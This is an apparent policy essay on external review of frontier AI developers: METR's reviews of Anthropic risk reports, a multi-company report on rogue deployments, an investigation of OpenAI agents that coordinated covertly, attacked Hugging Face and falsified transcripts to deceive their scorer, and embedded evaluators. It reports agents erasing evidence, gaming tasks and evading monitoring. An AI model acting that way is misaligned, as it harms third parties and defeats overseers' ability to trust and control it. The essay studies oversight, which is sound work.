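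Employees can also object if they think the public version leaves out too much. Until July 2026, the policy required Anthropic to share the unredacted report with all staff who had regular clearance. Version 3.4 requires it to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, while the rest see a minimally redacted one. Anthropic says it made the change because the company has grown and some of the information is sensitive.

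### The annual compliance review

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. This reviewer might check whether a risk report came out on time or reached the board, but not whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic has not committed to publishing the results. The rules on conflicts of interest, the Trust's approval and the freedom to publish apply only to the external review of risk reports, so the compliance review is closer to independent assurance.

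This matters because a missed procedure is one of the easiest deficiencies to prove. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that staff would not rush them. The change may have been reasonable, but outsiders knew of the lapses only because Anthropic chose to disclose them. Similarly, if Anthropic substantiates a staff report that it has violated the policy and finds a material safety risk, it must notify the board but can decide whether to inform the public.

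### METR's first two reviews

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Anthropic had not concluded that any of the models was highly capable, so the policy's two conditions did not require these reviews.

The first review, in October 2025, covered a pilot report on sabotage, the risk that a model might secretly work against its users. METR saw the unredacted report, sample data from Anthropic's earlier tests of its Claude 4 models, and the evidence behind Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4 had not passed a threshold for autonomy. It also saw a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams. Under version 3.4, Anthropic doesn't promise an outside reviewer any of these extra materials. The critique was probably especially useful because it showed METR which objections the company already knew about.

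In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR (2026) disagreed mainly with Anthropic's confidence in its alignment assessment, a set of tests for harmful tendencies. METR thought the model might have recognised that it was being tested and behaved better as a result. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

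METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misbehaviour was very low, though not negligible. It admitted that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions. It recommends the review of the earlier version to readers. If METR had reviewed only the revised text, readers would have had no record of what Anthropic claimed before an outsider objected.

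### The February 2026 report

METR again published two versions when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. That part concluded that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic argued that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level AI researcher, and treated this as an early sign of what the model could do in other fields. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for its models to be informative.

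Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of its follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report, and some results of its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available to employees was "unlikely", which covered any chance below 50%, so even if everyone had chosen it, the result could not have distinguished a 1% chance from a 45% chance. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting employees enter any percentage.

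Five of the 16 employees at first gave answers that differed from the rest, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In fact, one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic had followed up only on the worrying answers, which tends to bias a survey toward reassuring results, because employees who had given reassuring answers were not asked to reconsider.

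METR also raised an objection that would apply even to a perfect survey. If models write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while humans only choose the direction, research is not fully automated. But the models may still have sped it up enormously, which could be just as dangerous as full automation.

METR's original review covers the report as it stood on 27 April 2026. The updated review leaves out two issues because METR expected Anthropic to correct them.

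| Issue | METR's rating | Original review | Updated review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one | Significant | Yes | No |
| The report omitted the word "modest" when it described the software improvements | Minor | Yes | No |
| The lowest answer covered every chance below 50% | Significant | Yes | Yes |
| Employees may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant | Yes | Yes |
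| Anthropic gave no explicit argument for treating AI research as an early sign of automation in other fields | Significant | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic overlooked large acceleration without full automation | Significant | Yes | Yes |
| The follow-up conversations may have biased the answers | Minor | Yes | Yes |
| The survey's title and wording may have encouraged low estimates | Minor | Yes | Yes |
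| Only 16 people took part | Minor | Yes | Yes |

The two corrections concern how Anthropic described its evidence, and neither makes the evidence stronger. In both versions, METR agrees that the risk was very low but finds the report's evidence inadequate to show this. METR relied instead on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. METR would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only had the original report.

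This makes the agreement less reassuring for later models. Months of public use give a reviewer some evidence about a model that is on sale, but not about a stronger one that the company uses only internally. METR's ratings are also easy to misread. METR rates a problem "critical" only if it makes METR disagree with the key conclusion, and it relied on the outside evidence to agree. A reader who sees no critical issues might therefore think that Anthropic had made a much better case than it had.

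METR received the first documents for this review on 6 March. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements after 19 days and a draft after 39, and published the review after 63 days, on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to which the review did not apply. Anthropic could veto publication, but it allowed METR to speak publicly about the review throughout. This made the veto less dangerous, because people who had heard of the review would have noticed if it never appeared.

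### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the 186-page report raises Anthropic's rating of the risk of misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also discloses an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests, which led the company to raise its earlier rating of chemical and biological risk. The gap is a clearer deficiency in safety practice than anything METR had found in its reviews of the risk reports. METR had not examined the chemical and biological sections of the February report, but reading them would probably not have revealed the gap, since Anthropic itself had not noticed it.

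METR reviewed two sections of the August report, with very different access to each. For the section on misalignment, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, which is roughly the access the policy provides, and described their review as relatively lightweight. The policy would also have let them publish anything that was not confidential, but Anthropic kept a veto because the review took place under an earlier agreement. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

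METR had far more information for the section on automated research. It spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about recursive self-improvement (AI that speeds up the development of better AI). METR saw test scores for every model the company had built, including three better than any available to the public, and interviewed the people building them. It estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

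These figures bear on the rule for compulsory review. In August Anthropic stated that it did not believe its models had crossed the threshold for automated research, but METR found it plausible that the July models already had. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought after reading METR's findings and the policy that AI progress seemed to have passed the mark for "dramatic acceleration". METR's best estimate for October is right at a doubling, with a range that extends well to either side, so reasonable people could disagree. But only Anthropic's opinion determines whether a heavily redacted report must undergo review. If Anthropic disagreed with METR that a model had crossed the threshold, the policy would not require a review, even if METR were right.

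Readers can't easily settle the disagreement themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is a serious concern, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help competitors do the same and so increase the danger METR was trying to measure. But the best evidence that a method speeds up research will often reveal something about the method, so this reason could justify redacting nearly everything of interest on the subject, even if the company applied it carefully.

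The reviews of the August report appeared 67 and 83 days after it. These periods are not strictly comparable with the policy's 30 days, which run from the day the reviewer receives the report. But the investigation of automated research took 11 weeks and could hardly have been done in 30 days. A company that wants both quick comments and a thorough examination probably needs to let reviewers start before it finishes its own report.

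### Who writes the rules

Anthropic wrote the policy and can change it. The board must consult the Trust about amendments but doesn't need its consent, and outside reviewers have no say. Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle. In his later *Anthropic Risk Report*, he predicts that if a model technically crosses a developer's threshold but seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically falls short. He still wants them to honour thresholds in cases that seem not to count, because otherwise a commitment means little.

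The July revision shows why this is hard to judge. Anthropic specified that a model has not crossed the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Suppose that other sources of progress are running out and that progress would have halved without AI, but AI has kept it at its former rate. Research is then going twice as fast as it would without AI, but the model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant for runaway acceleration. That position is coherent, but the revision also narrowed the conditions for compulsory review a few months before METR found that Anthropic's models had plausibly met them.

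Other revisions strengthened outside review. The April revision gave the Trust its powers over reviews, and the July revision requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public version of a report. Anthropic must also publish each new version of the rules by the day it takes effect and record the changes, so outsiders can at least see when the rules become weaker.

Anthropic replies to such criticism that there were no well-established organisations or procedures for this kind of review, and that it is treating the practice as an experiment. Much of this is right, since rules fixed in advance would probably have contained mistakes, and Anthropic made one of its revisions after readers pointed out unclear wording. Anthropic also argues that, ideally, third parties would govern all the relevant developers and decide which of their safety arguments are adequate.

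But a lack of experience is a better reason for changing the rules than for letting the company alone decide when a review is required. Anthropic could give that decision to the Trust, which already approves the reviewers, or require a full review whenever an outside reviewer finds that a model has plausibly crossed the threshold. Neither change would need an established profession of AI auditors. The reply also gets weaker as METR publishes more reviews.

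There is little sign so far of a similar practice at other companies. METR lists no review of another developer's periodic risk report. The closest is its October 2025 review of OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, which led to recommendations and a follow-up by OpenAI, but it covered only one release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered several developers, but METR wrote that assessment itself, with the companies' agreement.

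## Outside assessments and incident investigations that companies agree to

A reviewer of a risk report responds to claims the company chose to make. In three engagements in 2026, METR instead gathered evidence inside AI companies and wrote its own account, working with a researcher from Redwood Research in two of them. The companies still chose whether to take part, and the agreements gave them different degrees of control over what the public could read.

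| | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation | Review of OpenAI's monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| When the work took place | Assessment window of 16 February to 16 March | Six days between 29 July and 16 August | 21 July to 11 August |
| Publication | 19 May | 26 August | 22 October |
| What the public received | A detailed report | A detailed report | A broad summary of a 61-page report |
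| What the company could remove | Any non-public information about itself | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Sensitive information |
| Whether the authors could disclose redactions | Yes | Yes | Not independently |
| Place on the scale of publication rights | Disclosed redaction, weakened by silent exit | Disclosed redaction | Undisclosed redaction |

### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

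METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs on its own without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their models were improving.

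METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy and made minor edits in response, but no company could approve or reject the text. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some evaluation reports for approval.

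METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very hard to shut down. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the access let METR state this limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. Some of the evidence could only have come from the companies, which privately told METR about incidents in which their agents had misbehaved. METR combined these with incidents from public documents and cheating it had caught in its own tests.

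The report was specific even though the companies controlled the facts. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) highlighted two of its cases, both involving named companies. An OpenAI agent ignored an instruction to use particular software and inserted code to erase the evidence. An Anthropic agent exploited a loophole in its task although the programmer had told it not to cheat. These cases were probably embarrassing for both companies, though METR's collection also includes incidents that companies had already made public.

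Still, METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. If METR had found that one company failed to monitor 5% of its agents, the company could have stopped METR from publishing the figure or let METR publish it only without the company's name.

### What the redaction statement covered

METR states at the top of the report that, apart from gaps noted in the text, no participating company removed anything important to METR's conclusions. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. It also says that the companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not mark these.

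This sensibly keeps notes about trivia out of a report, but a deficiency can matter to the public without mattering to the reviewer's conclusion. If METR already had enough evidence that monitoring was uneven, it could have reached the same conclusion without the figure of 5%. The redaction statement would then have been accurate, but readers would not have learned that a particular company had left agents unmonitored.

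Readers have more reason to believe a clean statement from METR because it has also published warnings, such as the one Mowshowitz quotes from its study of accelerating research at Anthropic.

METR admits leaving out some unflattering claims, but by its own account they were weak and marginal, so the concession is modest. However, it mentions leaving out weak claims only when they are unflattering. If it kept equally weak claims that flattered a company, the report would be biased towards the companies, even though each omission was defensible.

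METR's effort to avoid inviting comparisons between companies does more to weaken accountability. Bovens' definition requires an actor who must answer for its conduct, but a single verdict covering four companies' internal agents gives none of them much to answer for. A company with poor monitoring can assume the verdict describes the others.

### Silent exit

A company could leave the pilot at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not tell the public that it had left. METR prepared the private reports before seeking that approval, so a company could read METR's assessment of it and then decide whether to stay.

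For example, suppose five companies join, and their systems monitor 99%, 97%, 95%, 90% and 60% of what their agents do. The company at 60% reads its private report and leaves. METR would then truthfully report that monitoring at the participating companies ranged from 90% to 99%, with an average of about 95%. With the fifth company included, the average would have been 88% and the lowest figure 60%. The redaction statement would not help, because METR's wording covers only the participating companies.

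Readers can't tell whether anything like this happened. METR's *Featured Research* lists xAI among the companies that have given it access for its evaluations, but xAI does not appear in the Frontier Risk Report. METR may not have invited xAI, or xAI may have declined or left. Letting companies leave silently is therefore a little unfair to those that never took part, since they can't easily show that they didn't leave because of a bad result.

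METR was asking the companies to join a process with no established template, and it might have needed to let them leave silently to get them to agree. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a good report is worth 1 to a company, a bad one is worth −20, and the company thinks there is a 10% chance of a bad one. If it cannot leave, joining is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, and it refuses. If it can leave silently without penalty, joining is worth 0.9, and it accepts. But the public then sees the report only if it is good.

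A public exit might be a workable compromise. If leaving publicly does the company 5 units of harm, joining is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so the company still joins, and it leaves publicly if the report is bad. In this example, the company will join as long as the harm from leaving is less than 9. But that harm depends on what readers infer from a departure. If they treat it as proof of a terrible report, leaving does nearly as much harm as publication, and a cautious company won't join.

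So silent exit was probably a reasonable concession for the first attempt, though nobody outside the negotiations can know whether all four companies insisted on it. It is harder to defend for the repeat that METR tentatively planned for late 2026, because the companies have now seen what such a report looks like and METR itself wants clearer standards for what assessors and the public should learn.

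### The Hugging Face investigation

On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate serious misbehaviour by AI agents. According to The Decoder, METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, ideally through independent researchers. A day later, METR reached an agreement with OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

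METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI had been running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI can exploit known software vulnerabilities. OpenAI intended the agents to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared repository of software packages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

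The seven questions agreed with OpenAI covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed to the behaviour. The first six resemble questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI requested the last, which was also the most likely to place part of the cause outside the company. It was still worth asking, because ExploitGym's developers estimate that roughly 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat.

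The agreement left out three subjects from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

These exclusions matter because a deficiency is a gap in the company's practice, while the seven questions were almost entirely about the agents. The report's timeline shows what the investigators could not pursue. Agents gained administrator access to the package repository on 26 June. Their heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. OpenAI replaced the repository with a fresh copy on 6 July and approved new experiments on 7 July. Agents were exchanging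 messages again within about 20 hours of the first runs in the investigators' data.

The investigators had no mandate to judge whether OpenAI restarted too soon, so even with an unlimited right to publish, they could not have called the restart a deficiency on the basis of a proper inquiry. OpenAI may have had good reasons to think it had fixed the problem, and hindsight makes such decisions look worse than they were.

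OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. According to OpenAI's presentation at Black Hat, a security conference, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. OpenAI explained that the period started when a model first gained administrator access and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those dates make sense for studying the attack on Hugging Face, but they exclude what happened inside OpenAI before and after it.

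### Working with the company's data

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. The investigators could not query it. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a model that has just attacked another company is easy to justify, but it meant that the investigators could not test their explanations by rerunning the model with different instructions. They had to work from records of what it had already done.

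OpenAI supplied those records, and the investigators could request more but not search the company's systems themselves. They first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the earlier set. OpenAI had found these with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. Transcripts selected by a simple rule are better evidence than those selected for signs of intrusion, because an outsider can understand what the rule includes and the company has less room to choose what to hand over.

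The additional data corrected at least one mistake. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a joint project, but they learned on their third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. Without that visit, they might have published a quite different account of how the agents coordinated.

They also tested whether the new transcripts were nearly complete by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts had small gaps. A sample of 100 is too small for a very precise estimate, but it would almost certainly have exposed a large gap. If a fifth of the messages had come from missing agents, the chance of tracing all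 100 would have been about one in five billion (0.8^100).

The planned two days became six because of limitations that the investigators described in their drafts. This suggests that even a weak right to publish can improve access, since a company has a reason to complete the evidence if readers of an outside report will otherwise learn that it was incomplete. OpenAI may also simply have wanted to understand the incident, as its own investigation was still under way.

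The investigators had too much material to read themselves, and more goodwill would not have changed that. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million English words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for one transcript. Reading all 1,300 transcripts would take 130,000 hours, or about 65 working years. The investigators therefore left much of the work to AI agents and checked what they could by hand.

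The investigators mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose copies made up about 5% of the attackers. It made ordinary mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data in a draft chart, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was examining. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description. The AI analyst did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

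METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators, although they noticed no specific lie. Even a team that is independent of the company can rely on the company's model to understand the evidence. A competitor's model might reduce the conflict of interest, but a company may not want a rival's systems to process its most sensitive records.

### OpenAI's influence on the text

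OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each redaction, and the investigators could use the redaction statement to warn readers if they had been unable to describe something important. They reported no such omission.

Many of the redactions are marked in the public report. The private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 raw quotations. The authors paraphrased others in curly brackets, so readers can see where the evidence is second-hand. They also noted where OpenAI had removed quantitative details and information about how the internal model was trained and used.

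However, the investigation's narrow scope makes the clean statement about redactions less informative. Details of the model's training could explain its behaviour, but the investigators had agreed not to address how the behaviour arose in training, so removing those details could hardly affect their conclusions. A company that limits an investigation's questions therefore also limits which redactions can count as important.

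OpenAI's comments went beyond redactions, and the authors responded by correcting the report and editing its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Outside investigators commonly let the subject of a report point out errors, and this report would probably have been worse without that step. But emphasis and tone affect how seriously readers take a finding, and a statement about redactions would not cover changes to them. The authors stand by their substantive claims.

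OpenAI published its own report on the incident, based partly on the outside investigators' findings. The investigators did not see this report before publication, and checking it was not part of their remit, so its appearance alongside theirs does not mean they endorsed it.

### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

During the incident investigation, METR and Redwood Research were already examining OpenAI's internal monitoring under different terms. Each sent one researcher. CNA reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, and worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found weaknesses in the monitoring system.

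Unlike the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, the evaluators of OpenAI's monitoring system had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose redactions. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, they said the pilot was meant to find out what deep access to a company's internal infrastructure could look like, not to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public.

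The case for withholding most of such a report is strong, since the attacker it helped might be an AI agent. In the Hugging Face incident, agents read the published paper on ExploitGym, inferred from it how OpenAI would check their work, and spent days developing ways to deceive it. They were wrong about what OpenAI checked, but a detailed report on its monitoring would have given them better information.

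This argument supports redacting findings more than it supports hiding that they were redacted. Disclosing that OpenAI had removed a finding important to the authors' conclusions would help an attacker very little, and everyone else would know not to treat the summary as complete. The authors said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations. OpenAI has since moved in that direction with at least one reviewer. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its later placement at the company.

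Even from the full 61 pages, the public might have learned little about OpenAI's monitoring in October. The outside researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. The review was probably most useful to OpenAI, which received detailed findings it could act on, as it would from a good internal audit.

The team investigating the attack could publish in detail but could not assess safeguards, while the team assessing a major safeguard could publish only a summary. Neither agreement therefore allowed a detailed public assessment of how far OpenAI's safeguards had failed in July.

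### The dispute over independence

Critics object that a company should not call an investigation independent when it chooses the dates, agrees to the questions, supplies the data and can redact the result. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* argues more broadly that companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public. Air-accident investigators, by comparison, do not need an invitation from the airline. Some critics add that the company gets public credit for openness while the investigators depend on its goodwill to be invited back.

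Most of this criticism describes the terms accurately, and METR disclosed many of them itself. METR defends the engagements by pointing to what they produced. In its view, bringing in outsiders early is very valuable, and the Hugging Face investigation set an excellent precedent. The disagreement is about how much such an investigation can show when the company would rather not disclose something, since the critics mostly do not claim that METR's findings were wrong.

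The best example of what outsiders added is their explanation of the agents' motive. In July, according to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the benchmark. A month later, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They could already generate the answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. At least 20% of the agents in the data showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained successful small-scale falsifications.

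This account is more worrying than one of stolen answers because the agents worked together to deceive the systems checking them. METR found that, in the cases it saw, the deception was aimed at the scorer and not at humans. A company writing alone might have reached the same conclusion, but it would have had less reason to dwell on it. The review of OpenAI's monitoring also supports METR's side, since it found new weaknesses in a system that OpenAI's own staff had built and were running.

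Nobody can say exactly what OpenAI would have published without METR's involvement, because OpenAI was learning about the incident at the same time as the investigators and drew on their work. It also disclosed some damaging facts on its own. One of the investigators wrote in a personal account on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the investigation started a week before OpenAI's Black Hat talk. That talk covered the message boards in use since May and the continuing compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, both of which the agreement had excluded from the investigation. The public learned more about those subjects from the company than from the investigators, but without any outside check.

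OpenAI also could not have kept the attack secret, because Hugging Face had its own records and published its own timeline. Tom's Guide reports that METR is now investigating Anthropic's incidents, in which models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Those organisations may also hold some of the evidence. A company whose agents had damaged only its own systems would face less pressure to invite outside investigators, and under terms like these it could decline to do so without explanation.

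## Evaluators placed inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer who works inside an AI developer, with access to internal systems, documents or staff. After the Hugging Face attack, METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI to answer seven agreed questions. An embedded evaluator stays longer and, with this access, has some chance of noticing a problem outside any agreed list of questions. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced embedded evaluator programmes in the autumn of 2026, on very different terms.

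### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which argued that AI companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said the evaluators would have access "comparable to an employee's". They could observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to staff. They could also check that the company was keeping its safety commitments, and report incidents.

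OpenAI's Sam Altman made his own pledge the day Amodei's essay was published. He promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal company systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

Neither phrase is precise, because employees don't all see the same things. For example, not all of Anthropic's staff can see its unredacted risk report, so an evaluator with an average employee's access could miss the most sensitive parts. A better standard, which METR suggested in October and Mother Jones quotes, is access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee "studying similar questions".

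The phrases also leave open what evaluators can publish, and an ordinary employee can publish almost nothing about the company's internal work.

### Accenture's two roles

Anthropic's first partner was the consultancy Accenture. Faculty, an AI company Accenture acquired, leads the work. This includes testing models, trying to make them misbehave, and checking their safeguards. Accenture did not give the team's size in its press release.

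Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money is for building capacity in embedded evaluation, while Accenture calls it investment in AI safety, which could include much more. Under either description, the money isn't a budget for examining Anthropic. The partnership is non-exclusive. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Accenture will do similar work for other developers, and Anthropic will use other evaluators.

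Accenture did not mention publication in its press release, and Anthropic said only that embedded evaluators "can" report incidents and inform the public. In October, CNA reported that Anthropic's partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage and gave them more limited access and publication rights. A month after Anthropic presented the Accenture partnership as a step towards its pledge, Accenture apparently did not yet have the access the pledge described.

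Accenture also sells Anthropic's products. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its model Claude. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, in the tool's largest deployment so far. The companies planned products for banks, hospitals and governments, and Accenture now advertises a security platform they launched together.

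Suppose Faculty found that 5% of Anthropic's agents ran without monitoring. If it published this, Accenture's consultants would have to explain the finding to clients they had just advised to adopt Claude. Faculty's managers would feel that pressure even if nobody at Anthropic made a threat.

Accenture's size helps to some extent, because it could survive losing Anthropic's contract much more easily than a small evaluation firm could. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even if Anthropic paid it $200 million a year for evaluation, an invented and probably generous figure, this would be only 0.3% of the total. Accenture also has no obvious reason to favour Anthropic over its main competitor, OpenAI. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. But Accenture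 has a reason to avoid findings that would put clients off AI in general.

Whether Accenture counts as independent depends on the definition. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally, a standard Accenture could plausibly meet. On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter that set a stricter standard. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's condition that evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies. Accenture clearly does not meet this condition.

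### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams. This is more useful than a general promise of employee-like access, because it specifies which employees METR's access is compared to. Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

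The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, since evaluators may also work for its competitors. But Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Architecture can matter for safety, for example if it affects whether a model reasons in text that a monitor can read.

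Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR can criticise in public. If METR's team learned about the 5% of agents without monitoring, perhaps from a conversation with an engineer, it could compare the lists itself and publish the figure. Anthropic might require METR not to identify the unmonitored systems, but the deficiency would still become public. Under the announced terms, METR is therefore an accountability body, at least while the placement lasts. No serious disagreement that would test these terms has yet become public.

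METR pays for the work itself and says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question its independence because it has ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Ties to investors do not contradict METR's statement, which covers only AI companies and their executives. The publication terms stop Anthropic from suppressing findings, but they do not remove this kind of conflict, because an evaluator sympathetic to the company may not look for problems.

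To protect Anthropic's secrets, METR keeps the team's work from its other researchers, even those working with Anthropic on other projects. The precaution is reasonable, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. But the separation leaves the six team members with fewer colleagues who can check their reasoning, and it makes it harder for METR to compare Anthropic with OpenAI, where it also has a placement.

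Some security specialists doubt that six people are enough. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Global Security Mag that the team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents, and that whatever it failed to review would never appear in a press release. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more enthusiastic and hoped the practice would become standard. Krell is probably right that six people can't audit the whole company, but they can still be useful, because staff who know that evaluators might look at any part of their work have a reason to keep all of it in order. That effect depends on the evaluators choosing what to look at.

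### Earning better terms

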